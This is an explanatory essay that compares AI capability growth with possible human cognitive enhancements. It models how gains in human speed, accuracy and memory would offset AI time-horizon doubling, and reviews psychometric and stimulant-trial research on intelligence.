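Outside software, researchers usually compare AI systems with human experts on the same test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews these comparisons and gives most weight to those that outsiders had checked. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems computed for days. In 2025 a newer system reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

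Other comparisons deserve more doubt. One AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of a set of difficult medical cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists who could not search the internet or consult colleagues, and the company that made the system ran the study. Across the comparisons that remain credible despite such objections, Margondai and colleagues find that AI has typically gone from performing well below experts to matching or surpassing them in one or two years.

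People still lead in some areas, including long work that has to be reliable. In one comparison, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32. People are also better at knowing when they might be wrong, while language models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. People learn from far less text or speech, too. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

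Much of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. The 32-hour comparison, for example, predates agents that can do a week's work. Margondai and colleagues also list solving unfamiliar problems as a human strength. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which the best AI systems scored under 5% when it appeared in 2025.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts players in game-like environments where they must work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans solve all the environments and that the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model that September, gives a score of 99.9%. The foundation confirmed this result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but the model had used software features that OpenAI designed to manage its memory of the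 game. It scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models.

Which AI score to compare with people depends partly on which tools the AI should be allowed to use, much like deciding whether a person may take notes. Human scores also need careful interpretation, because a group can collectively solve every puzzle in a test even when most of its members would fail on some. Essentially every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 had been solved by at least some people, but only 62% of attempts succeeded. Once an AI system scores 100%, the test can't measure how far ahead of people it is.

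### What a faster person would be worth

A simple model can turn an increase in human speed into months of AI progress. Suppose that an AI system's horizon doubles every D months. Suppose also that an enhancement makes everyone k times faster at every task, once and permanently, with no change in how often they make mistakes and no effect on how AI develops. Every task then takes people 1/k of the time it used to, so the horizon, which METR states in human time, falls by the factor k. The trend restores it after

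time bought = D × log₂(k) months,

where log₂(k) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to k.

| Increase in human speed | D = 3 months | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 times | 10.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 |

A drug that made everyone 20% faster would gain people about a month at recent rates of AI progress. A tenfold increase, which is far more than anyone expects from a drug, would gain them about a year. For questions that models answer without written reasoning, where D is about 12 months, doubling human speed would gain a year, and a tenfold increase would gain more than three years.

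The enhancement doesn't make the AI system fail more often. Suppose the system completes half of the tasks that take people 40 hours. If people become twice as fast, those tasks take them 20 hours and the system's horizon drops from 40 hours to 20, but the system still completes half of the tasks. The enhancement also doesn't change the date when AI will first be able to do a particular project.

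Enhancing people's productivity would delay the date on which an AI system can match a person's output over a given period. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour horizon. If a system's horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach year-long tasks in about 23 months. If people got twice as much done in a year, the system would need about 27 months to reach tasks as large as their new yearly output.

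The four-month delay also applies to every later milestone of this kind, so enhanced people remain closer to AI than they would otherwise be. But the horizon keeps doubling. To hold it constant, everyone would have to become twice as fast every four months, or eight times as fast every year.

The differences between people are already larger than the changes most imaginable enhancements would make. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler uses for the spread between people corresponds to almost five months of AI progress when D is 4. If a specialist really is ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer, that difference corresponds to about 13 months. Anyone using the formula therefore has to decide which people to compare with AI before estimating a drug's effect on them.

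The horizon also leaves out how fast the AI system works. OpenAI reports, based on simulations, that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes and scores lower. A person whose working speed doubled between the two models would barely have gained on the AI's speed.

### What a more accurate person would be worth

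Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose every step of a task has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Someone who gets 1% of steps wrong has a 0.99ⁿ probability of completing n steps without error, which falls to half at about 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.5%, the probability falls to half at about 138 steps. On a 138-step task, the more accurate person succeeds half the time and the other only a quarter of the time.

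Halving a person's error rate also doubles the length of task she can manage at any other success rate. At 80% success, that length rises from 22 steps to 44. Since an AI system's horizon doubles every D months, halving human errors offsets D months of AI progress, as does doubling human speed. But greater accuracy lets a person finish tasks she would usually have failed, while greater speed mostly reduces the time she takes on tasks she could already do.

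Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that much the same model fits METR's data on AI. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person, so its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

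Under the model, an 80% horizon should be about a third as long as a 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the first was about a quarter of the second. A 99% horizon should be about one seventieth as long as a 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could do only about 35 minutes' work with 99% reliability.

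People did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk, that implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant risk.

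Ord later changed his mind about AI. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in 2026 analyses by Hamilton and Ord, the risk of failure seemed to fall as a task went on, for both AI agents and people. Hamilton described the decline with a number called the shape, which is 1 when the risk is constant and lower when it falls. He got about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

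Zhao shows that such curves can't settle the matter, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It fails 28% of one-hour tasks, but it succeeds only about 7% less often on eleven-hour tasks than on ten-hour tasks. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

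This affects how much greater accuracy would help. If Hamilton's shape for people describes what happens within a task, halving the risk of failure at every moment would make the tasks that people complete half the time about 6.5 times as long. If the shape comes only from mixing people and tasks that each have a constant risk, halving the risk would double the length. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI would take almost eleven months to match the first gain and four months to match the second.

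Running an agent on the same task several times can help distinguish these explanations. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than the horizon for one. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría found it only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter in METR's data, which in Zhao's model means the risk rises as the task goes on.

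Zhao's own test used pairs of runs. For five leading models in METR's older data, it gave evidence against both a constant and a falling risk. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both tests assume that runs of the same task are otherwise independent, and Zhao acknowledges that human time may be only a loose guide to difficulty. In that case, an agent might solve some week-long tasks every time and others never. METR's data give this some support, since an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if runs were independent.

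If so, an agent often fails because a particular task is beyond it, and making fewer slips per step would not help much. The error model may describe people better, because someone who can do every step of a tax return may still copy one figure wrongly. But people also go back and fix their mistakes. In the model, catching half of one's errors before they do harm helps as much as making half as many.

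### Bottlenecks

People spend only part of the working day thinking, so thinking faster speeds up only part of their work. A chemist might spend 20 hours a week reading and planning and another 20 waiting for reactions to finish. If she thinks twice as fast, her 40 hours of work take 30, so she is 1.33 times as fast overall. Even if her thinking took no time, the work would still take 20 hours, so she would be only twice as fast.

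This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with many processors. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Putting this speed-up into the earlier formula, with a doubling every four months, gives the months bought by faster thinking.

| Increase in thinking speed | Thinking is all of the work | Thinking is 80% of the work | Thinking is half of the work |
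|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 13.3 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 9.3 | 4.0 |

When thinking is half of the work, becoming ten times faster at it saves less time than becoming twice as fast at everything. This calculation, known as Amdahl's law, assumes that the other work doesn't change and that it can't be done at the same time as the thinking. But a chemist can plan her next experiment while the current one runs, so she spends less time waiting.

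AI systems face bottlenecks too, since an agent that needs the result of a chemical reaction has to wait as long as she does. They can also change what limits her. If a laboratory robot reduced her waiting to almost nothing, thinking would fill her remaining 20 hours, and doubling its speed would make her twice as fast overall instead of 1.33 times. If AI took over the reading and planning instead, thinking faster would gain her almost nothing.

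Accuracy has the same kind of limit. If half of a person's errors come from carelessness and half from faulty instruments, halving the careless ones only lowers an error rate of 1% per step to 0.75%. The longest task she can complete without error half the time then grows from about 69 steps to about 92, again a gain of 1.33 times.

### Speed, memory and accuracy compared

Memory has no separate formula because in these models it helps only by saving time or preventing errors. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week looking things up. A perfect memory would make her at most 1.11 times as fast, a gain of about 18 days when D is 4. Suppose instead that 60% of her errors come from forgetting something, such as a condition she read ten pages earlier. A perfect memory would then cut her error rate from 1% to 0.4%, giving her a 50% chance of completing 173 steps instead of 69, a gain of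 more than five months. These shares are invented, but they illustrate why better memory is likely to help more by preventing mistakes than by saving time. A notebook can already store many of the facts a person would otherwise have to remember, but it helps only if she realises she needs to look something up.

On long tasks, greater accuracy helps the most. A twofold gain in speed and a twofold gain in accuracy are worth the same number of months, but accuracy also lets a person finish longer tasks, and it has more room to improve. If someone who makes errors on 1% of steps checks every step and catches nine errors in ten, her error rate falls to 0.1%, and the longest task she has a 50% chance of completing grows from 69 steps to almost 700. If checking a step takes as long as doing it, a person who works twice as fast can do and check each step in the time she used to need just to do it.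 An unenhanced person could reach the same accuracy by taking twice as long, so the enhancement still only saves time. This matters most when there is a deadline, as in an operating theatre or a trading room.

On tasks that have few steps, or where mistakes are easy to fix, speed helps more than accuracy. Someone sorting holiday photos gains little from making half as many errors, but working twice as fast halves the time she needs.

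All of these estimates depend on a fixed doubling time, which may be their weakest assumption. From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined how quickly AI was improving at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though METR considered that share very uncertain.

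The public can't check this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. But if progress did double in speed and the horizon also grew twice as fast, its doubling time would fall from four months to two, and every enhancement would give people half as much time. Enhanced researchers might shorten that time further by improving AI.

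The models also treat every task as one that people can do with enough time and few enough mistakes. METR has already found tasks for which this is false. When none of the people it tests can complete a task, it has to estimate how long a person would take. An enhancement that doubled everyone's speed would halve that estimate, even if nobody could do the task at any speed.

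## Correlational studies and rare cases: can speed and memory rise without general intelligence?

People who react quickly and hold a lot in mind also tend to do well on intelligence tests. It is therefore uncertain whether a drug could improve speed or working memory without also raising general intelligence. The answer depends on why these abilities are correlated.

### How psychologists extract g

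Suppose a large group of people takes four tests: shape puzzles, vocabulary, arithmetic, and copying symbols quickly. A psychologist calculates the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. The correlation is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
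| Arithmetic | | | 0.30 |

In the simplest model, each score has two parts:

score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test,

where the loading is the test's correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Nobody can observe g, but the psychologist can work backwards to the loadings. For the shapes test, she multiplies its correlations with vocabulary and arithmetic, divides by the correlation between those two tests, and takes the square root: √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. The other loadings come out at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that g accounts for, so here g accounts for 64% of the variation in the shapes test, 25% in copying and about 44% on average.

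Two vocabulary tests correlate more closely with each other than their loadings on g predict, so psychologists add group factors for abilities such as verbal or visual skill. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* explains that the group factors also correlate with one another, which puts g at the top of a hierarchy.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised about a century ago that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. For example, the mind might have 100 independent processes, with each test using a random set of them: 64 for shapes, 49 for vocabulary, 36 for arithmetic and 25 for copying. The shapes and vocabulary tests would share about 31 processes by chance. If each score is the sum of the processes the test uses, the correlation between the two tests is the number they share divided by √(64 × 49), which is 0.56. The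 other correlations also match the table, on average, and factor analysis would extract a g with the same loadings.

The two models have very different implications for raising g. If g is a single cause, raising it by one SD raises the shapes score by 0.8 SD and the copying score by 0.5 SD. In Thomson's model, improving one process by one SD raises the shapes score by only 0.125 SD, provided the test uses that process. Matching a one-SD rise in g would take about ten such improvements at once.

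### How closely speed and working memory track intelligence

Tests of mental speed typically use tasks so easy that everyone would get them right with enough time, such as pressing whichever of four buttons matches a light. In *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, Sheppard and Vernon (2008) combined 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that people with higher intelligence scores were reliably faster. For some measures, the link tended to strengthen as the tasks became more complex. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) tested 2,196 people from three age groups in the west of Scotland and found that the link also varies with age.

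*Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes almost every measure of speed as moderately correlated with general intelligence. A moderate correlation allows many exceptions. If the correlation were 0.3, differences in speed would account for only 9% of the variation in intelligence. People two SDs above average in speed, faster than about 98% of the population, would have an average IQ of 109, and about a quarter of them would score below 100.

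Working memory is more closely tied to intelligence. Kyllonen and Christal's *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?* (1990) reports four studies with between 412 and 723 participants each. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes the kind of task they used. A person sees the letters H, N and C, then an instruction to add four, and has to answer L, R, G. Counting four letters forward is easy, but it is hard to keep one answer in mind while working out the next.

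Kyllonen and Christal estimated that working memory and reasoning ability correlate at between 0.80 and 0.90. But reasoning correlated more strongly with general knowledge, while working memory correlated more strongly with processing speed.

Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and found a much lower average correlation between working memory and g, 0.479 after correcting for the unreliability of the tests. They concluded that the two are not the same thing. Critics who reanalysed data of this kind put the correlation at about 0.7 to 0.85.

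Part of the disagreement comes from what each method filters out. Suppose the underlying abilities of working memory and reasoning correlate at 0.85, but each test has a loading of only 0.7 on the ability it measures. A test of one would then correlate with a test of the other at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.42. If each test has a reliability of 0.8, correcting for random error raises this only to 0.52, because the correction doesn't remove lasting skills specific to a test, such as skill with letters. Kyllonen and Christal used factor analysis to estimate what several working-memory tests have in common, which removes much of this test-specific skill. Their method is better suited to estimating how closely the underlying abilities correlate, although they compared working memory with reasoning, not the whole of g.

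The weaker the correlation between working memory and intelligence, the more often people with strong working memory will have below-average intelligence. Among people two standard deviations above average in working memory, about one in seven would be below average in intelligence if the correlation were 0.479, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if it were 0.85.

### What could cause the correlations

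According to the oldest of the main accounts in *Binet's Error*, speed produces g. In this view, everyone runs much the same mental program, but some people have a faster processor, which helps with every task. The main rival account attributes g to differences in cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking, such as by ignoring distractions.

Other psychologists think the limit on reasoning is working memory. Someone solving a logic puzzle has to keep track of the goal, the possibilities she has ruled out and the one she is testing. If she can hold only two of these, she will keep losing her place. Speed might matter too, because a faster thinker has more time between steps to rehearse what she is remembering.

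Spearman thought of g as mental energy, a resource that all mental work shares. On this view, improving one component would help the others only if it left them more energy.

Alternatively, speed, working memory and intelligence may all depend on another property of the brain. *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* suggests that more intelligent people may process information faster because of how their brain networks are organised. If so, increasing speed alone might not raise intelligence, just as surgically lengthening someone's arms would not make her legs grow, even though tall people tend to have both long arms and long legs. Sheppard and Vernon's review reports that shared genetic influences account for much of the correlation between speed and IQ. This is consistent with a common cause, but also with genes making people faster and that speed then making them more intelligent.

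Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory develops Thomson's idea. Each test question requires several mental processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes, while others, such as controlling attention, are needed for many kinds. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the theory holds that no single process is necessary for every question. Tests correlate because they use overlapping processes, especially those involved in attention and working memory. *The Role of Non-Cognitive Factors in the SAT Remains Unclear* illustrates this with the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose verbal and mathematical halves measure different abilities. On this theory, g is only an index that summarises those abilities, much as a total score does.

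The theory also implies a limit on what one improvement can achieve. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only if both are specific to the same kind of material. Strength elsewhere cannot make up for weakness in a general process. Suppose a problem requires someone to remember the goal, which she manages 90% of the time, and to resist a tempting wrong answer, which she manages 50% of the time. If the two are independent, she solves the problem 45% of the time. Perfect memory for the goal would raise this only to 50%, while improving her resistance from 50% to 60% would raise it to 54%.

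These accounts make different predictions about a treatment that improves only one component.

| Account | Only speed improves | Only working memory improves |
|---|---|---|
| Speed produces g | Most abilities improve | Little general effect |
| Working memory produces g | Reasoning improves only if speed also enlarges working memory | Reasoning improves on many kinds of problem |
| g is a shared resource | Other abilities improve only if faster thinking uses less of it | Other abilities improve only if remembering uses less of it |
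| A further property of the brain produces all three | No general effect | No general effect |
| Process overlap | Tasks that require the faster processes improve, unless another process holds them back | Many tasks improve, unless another process holds them back |

*Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* favours process overlap theory partly because it indicates which processes an intervention should target. That is a practical advantage, not evidence that the theory is true. Correlations between people can't settle which of these accounts is right, because several predict much the same correlations. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one component and see what happens to the others.

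### Making people faster with nicotine

In *Faster, but not smarter* (2018), Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues gave people nicotine through the skin to see whether faster thinking would raise their intelligence scores. A conference summary of the research, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports 47 participants. Each took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

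The experimenters measured speed with a task in which a person memorises a short list and then decides whether an item shown afterwards was on it. Nicotine shortened reaction times and made the P3 occur earlier. The P3 is an electrical brain response that occurs a few tenths of a second after a person sees something relevant to the task. Intelligence scores did not change significantly. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the result contradicts theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggested that brain structure affects both.

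That conclusion is too strong for an experiment of this size. The result for intelligence had a p-value of 0.078, which means a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if nicotine had no effect. The estimated effect on intelligence accounted for 5% of the variation, not far below the 8% for reaction time.

Even if speed does cause intelligence, the expected gain would be small. If nicotine made people faster by 0.3 SD, and a 0.3 correlation between speed and intelligence existed entirely because speed raises intelligence, then intelligence would rise by 0.09 SD, or about 1.4 IQ points. If scores from two sittings correlate at 0.85, an experiment with 47 people would reliably detect only gains of about 3.4 points or more. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large effect of speed than against any effect at all.

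A stimulant might also raise a person's score on a timed test just by helping them reach more of the questions, which could make a gain in speed alone look like a gain in general intelligence. This effect can't explain the whole correlation between speed and intelligence, because studies since the 1940s have found that people who work faster tend to score higher even without a time limit.

### Extraordinary memory for lists and for one's own life

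The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria spent about thirty years studying Solomon Shereshevsky, a man with an exceptional memory. Shereshevsky could repeat long lists of words or numbers, sometimes years after hearing them. He did this largely by turning each item into a vivid image.

Luria once gave Shereshevsky a table of numbers whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. Shereshevsky memorised it in his usual way without noticing the pattern. He also had trouble with metaphors and with recognising faces. LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, add that his exceptional memory did not extend to his own life, which he described living "as in a haze".

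Luria's account shows that someone can memorize a table perfectly and still miss something an ordinary reader would notice immediately. But it relies heavily on conversation and observation, so it can't show how Shereshevsky's reasoning compared with other people's on a standard scale.

LePort and colleagues studied people with almost the opposite ability, highly superior autobiographical memory. These people can say what they did on almost any date in their adult lives, and what day of the week it was, without using memory techniques. The researchers telephoned 115 adults who claimed to have this ability and quizzed them on public events, such as the date Jimmy Carter won the Nobel Peace Prize. Those who did well then had to describe what happened on ten random dates. Thirty-one people passed both quizzes, and eleven of them came to the laboratory.

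The researchers asked about events such as the first day at university and checked the answers against diaries, transcripts and weather records. The eleven remembered both public and personal events far better than other people of similar age, but they did about as well as the others on most standard laboratory memory tests.

Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, reviewed 20 studies of people with HSAM and found that their intelligence was generally normal, although one man, BB, scored in the 90th percentile. They did no better than others in tests of creative and critical thinking. Three of the five studies that tested digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, found average results. The exceptions were BB and a woman, AJ, whose general intelligence was normal. AJ also had trouble switching between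 rules, and described her memory as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting".

The advantage of people with highly superior autobiographical memory seems to lie in forgetting less. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, found that after a week these people remembered no more events than others did, but after a month, a year or ten years they remembered many more. The advantage also seems not to extend to other people's stories. In one experiment that Talbot and colleagues describe, an experimenter asked participants about their lives and told them stories in return. Weeks later, those with superior memories were better at recalling their own answers but no better at recalling the experimenter's stories. A lawyer with this ability might remember that it rained on the Tuesday she met a client ten years ago, but remember no more of the client's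 story than her colleagues would.

Superior autobiographical memory did not protect people from false memories. In a classic test, people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", and many later remember seeing "sleep", which was never on the list. People with superior autobiographical memory made this mistake as often as others, and they formed slightly more false memories in another test, where researchers gave participants misleading information.

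Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, ask why people with HSAM are not overwhelmed by so many memories. They hypothesize that these people are unusually good at keeping unwanted memories out of mind. This control would be another narrow ability if it worked only on memories. But if it worked on distractions of every kind, process overlap theory would predict better scores on many intelligence tests, which studies of HSAM have not generally found so far.

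These studies are good evidence that a vast memory for events doesn't require exceptional intelligence. The researchers selected people for their memories alone, so if such a memory greatly raised intelligence, the scores should show it. But the studies can't rule out a modest effect. LePort and colleagues compared 11 people with 15 others on most of their laboratory tests, and samples that small reliably detect only differences of more than one SD. Also, nobody tested these people before their memories became exceptional, so we don't know how intelligent they would have been without such memories.

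Larger samples will be hard to find. Brandt and Bakker (2017), in *Neuropsychological Investigation of “The Amazing Memory Man”*, estimate that the neuroscientific literature describes at most a few dozen people with this kind of memory, and at most a few dozen memory champions. The man they studied, MM, also had encyclopaedic general knowledge, but his intelligence was in the normal range too.

### Memory that comes from practice

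In 1980, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student known as S.F. had raised his digit span from about seven, which is ordinary, to 79 over some 20 months and more than 230 hours of practice. S.F. was a keen runner and remembered digits as running times. For example, he might store 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six.

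S.F. had therefore not enlarged his working memory in general. He had learned to group several digits into one item and store it in long-term memory by linking it to running times, which he knew well. He had no similar knowledge to link letters to, so although his score on a memory-span test rose tenfold with digits, it did not improve with letters. Similar training may still help people who can choose techniques for many kinds of material, but S.F.'s case is a reason not to infer a broad improvement from a single score.

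Memory athletes, who compete at memorising things such as shuffled packs of cards, use techniques that apply more widely. In the method of loci, a person imagines placing each item somewhere along a familiar route, then mentally walks the route to recall them. The neuroscientist Martin Dresler and his colleagues (2017) compared 23 leading memory athletes with people of similar age and intelligence, and also taught the method to beginners. Before training, the beginners remembered fewer than half of a list of 72 words. After practising for half an hour a day for six weeks, they remembered about 35 more, and they still had much of the gain four months later.

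Dresler and colleagues matched the memory athletes with people of equal intelligence, so intelligence alone doesn't explain the athletes' better memories. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether memory athletes are more intelligent than the public. The beginners are more informative about enhancement because they improved without any special talent, but they improved at recalling lists of words, which is not evidence of better reasoning.

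All of these people relied on long-term memory, including S.F., whose test was supposed to measure short-term storage. Their cases make it plausible that a drug or implant could greatly improve long-term memory without raising general intelligence, but they provide much less evidence about working memory, which is more closely tied to reasoning. AJ's above-average digit span and normal intelligence also provide little evidence, because a single person can easily depart from even a strong correlation, and repeating digits tests short-term storage more than the ability to work with what is stored. Testing whether a larger working memory improves reasoning requires experiments that enlarge it, as trials of working-memory training try to do.

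## Controlled trials of drugs, training and brain stimulation

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign who gets a treatment, or the order in which each person gets the treatments being compared. They usually report the effect in standard deviations (SD). By convention, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. An effect of 0.2 SD would move an average person ahead of about 58% of untreated people.

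### Stimulants on laboratory tests

Most trials of "smart drugs" use one of three prescription stimulants. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, modafinil for narcolepsy, and d-amphetamine for both. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who had slept normally.

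| Drug | Studies | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Abilities with significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating (0.28) |
| D-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a habitual response, and updating is the ability to replace information held in mind with newer information. The largest gain, in recall, would move an average person ahead of about two thirds of people who had taken a placebo.

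Roberts and colleagues found that d-amphetamine's average effect in healthy people was the same as methylphenidate's, but results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be zero or twice as large. Their conclusion that d-amphetamine does nothing for healthy people is therefore stronger than their data support.

The results for the other two drugs may be too favourable. Roberts and colleagues couldn't get usable data from 22 published papers, many of which had reported no effect. Methylphenidate's benefit for inhibitory control was also no longer significant when they removed any one of four studies. They analysed only single doses, so the results don't show the effects of taking a stimulant throughout a term or a career.

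The analysis did not cover general intelligence, and the gains look narrow. Methylphenidate improved recall, but its effect on switching between tasks was close to zero, and the data ruled out a benefit of 0.2 SD or more. Even the gain in recall may not come from better memory. *Doping in chess* attributes such gains to better concentration and adds that stimulants help tired people more.

*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that directly compared the stimulants methylphenidate, caffeine and modafinil. Methylphenidate improved recall a day after learning, and caffeine improved sustained attention. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test.

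Battleday and Brem (2015) were more optimistic in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, which reviewed studies without pooling their results. They thought modafinil probably improves executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their thinking. They found weaker evidence for attention and learning, and more reliable benefits on more complex tasks. They told Loria, who wrote *A new study reveals that certain drugs may make you smarter*, that complex tasks are closer to everyday life because people rarely spend a day using only one component of thinking. If they are right, simple laboratory tests may underestimate these drugs.

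### Chess players on stimulants

Chess is a convenient complex task because it has a precise scale of skill. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) gave 39 male players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo, each on a different day. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew which was which. Each day, a player took two doses and played twenty games against a computer program set to his own strength. He had 15 minutes for all his moves in a game and the program had six, according to McClain (2017), in *Proven*. Loria describes the players as well above beginners but below experts, with an average IQ of about 128.

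All three substances made the players slower. Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* gives an average of 9 minutes 13 seconds a game, compared with 7 minutes 17 seconds with the placebo. Players also lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, no substance significantly improved the results. Loria reports that scores were 6 to 8% higher with the substances than with the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

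Franke and colleagues then excluded the 183 games that players had lost on time. In the remaining 2,876, players scored significantly higher with methylphenidate and modafinil than with the placebo. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, puts the improvement at about 0.05 points a game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. It compares this to playing every game as white, the side that moves first. McClain reports gains of 13% with methylphenidate and 15% with modafinil. These are percentages of a score close to 0.5, so they equal about 0.065 and 0.075 points a game.

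Excluding games lost on time can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a player on a placebo wins 50 of 100 games and loses the rest, three of them by running out of time. Without those three, he has won 50 of 97, or 51.5%. Suppose the drug's only effect is to make him play more slowly when he is already losing, so that eight of his 50 losses are on time. Without those eight, he has won 50 of 92, or 54.3%. His score appears to improve even though he wins no more games.

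Franke and colleagues also found a benefit when they adjusted for the length of each game. But the drugs changed how long games lasted, so this analysis has a similar weakness. In the drugs' favour, the researchers had expected stimulants to impair thinking this complex, according to Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess*.

According to McClain, the researchers thought the drugs made players more able or willing to spend time on a decision, but didn't improve the quality of their thinking per unit of time. On the placebo, players used less than half of their 15 minutes, so they could have thought for longer without a drug. The trial didn't include a group told to take their time, so it can't show whether that advice would have worked as well as the drugs. Klaus Lieb, who led the study with Franke, told McClain that the games were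 too short and that other researchers needed to replicate the result.

### Packing a knapsack

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested stimulants on a different kind of complex task, in which time pressure hardly mattered. They gave 40 volunteers aged 18 to 35 a single dose of methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo at each of four sessions held at least a week apart. Again, neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which one had been given. At each session the volunteers worked on eight knapsack problems, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. They reached the limit in only about 1% of attempts.

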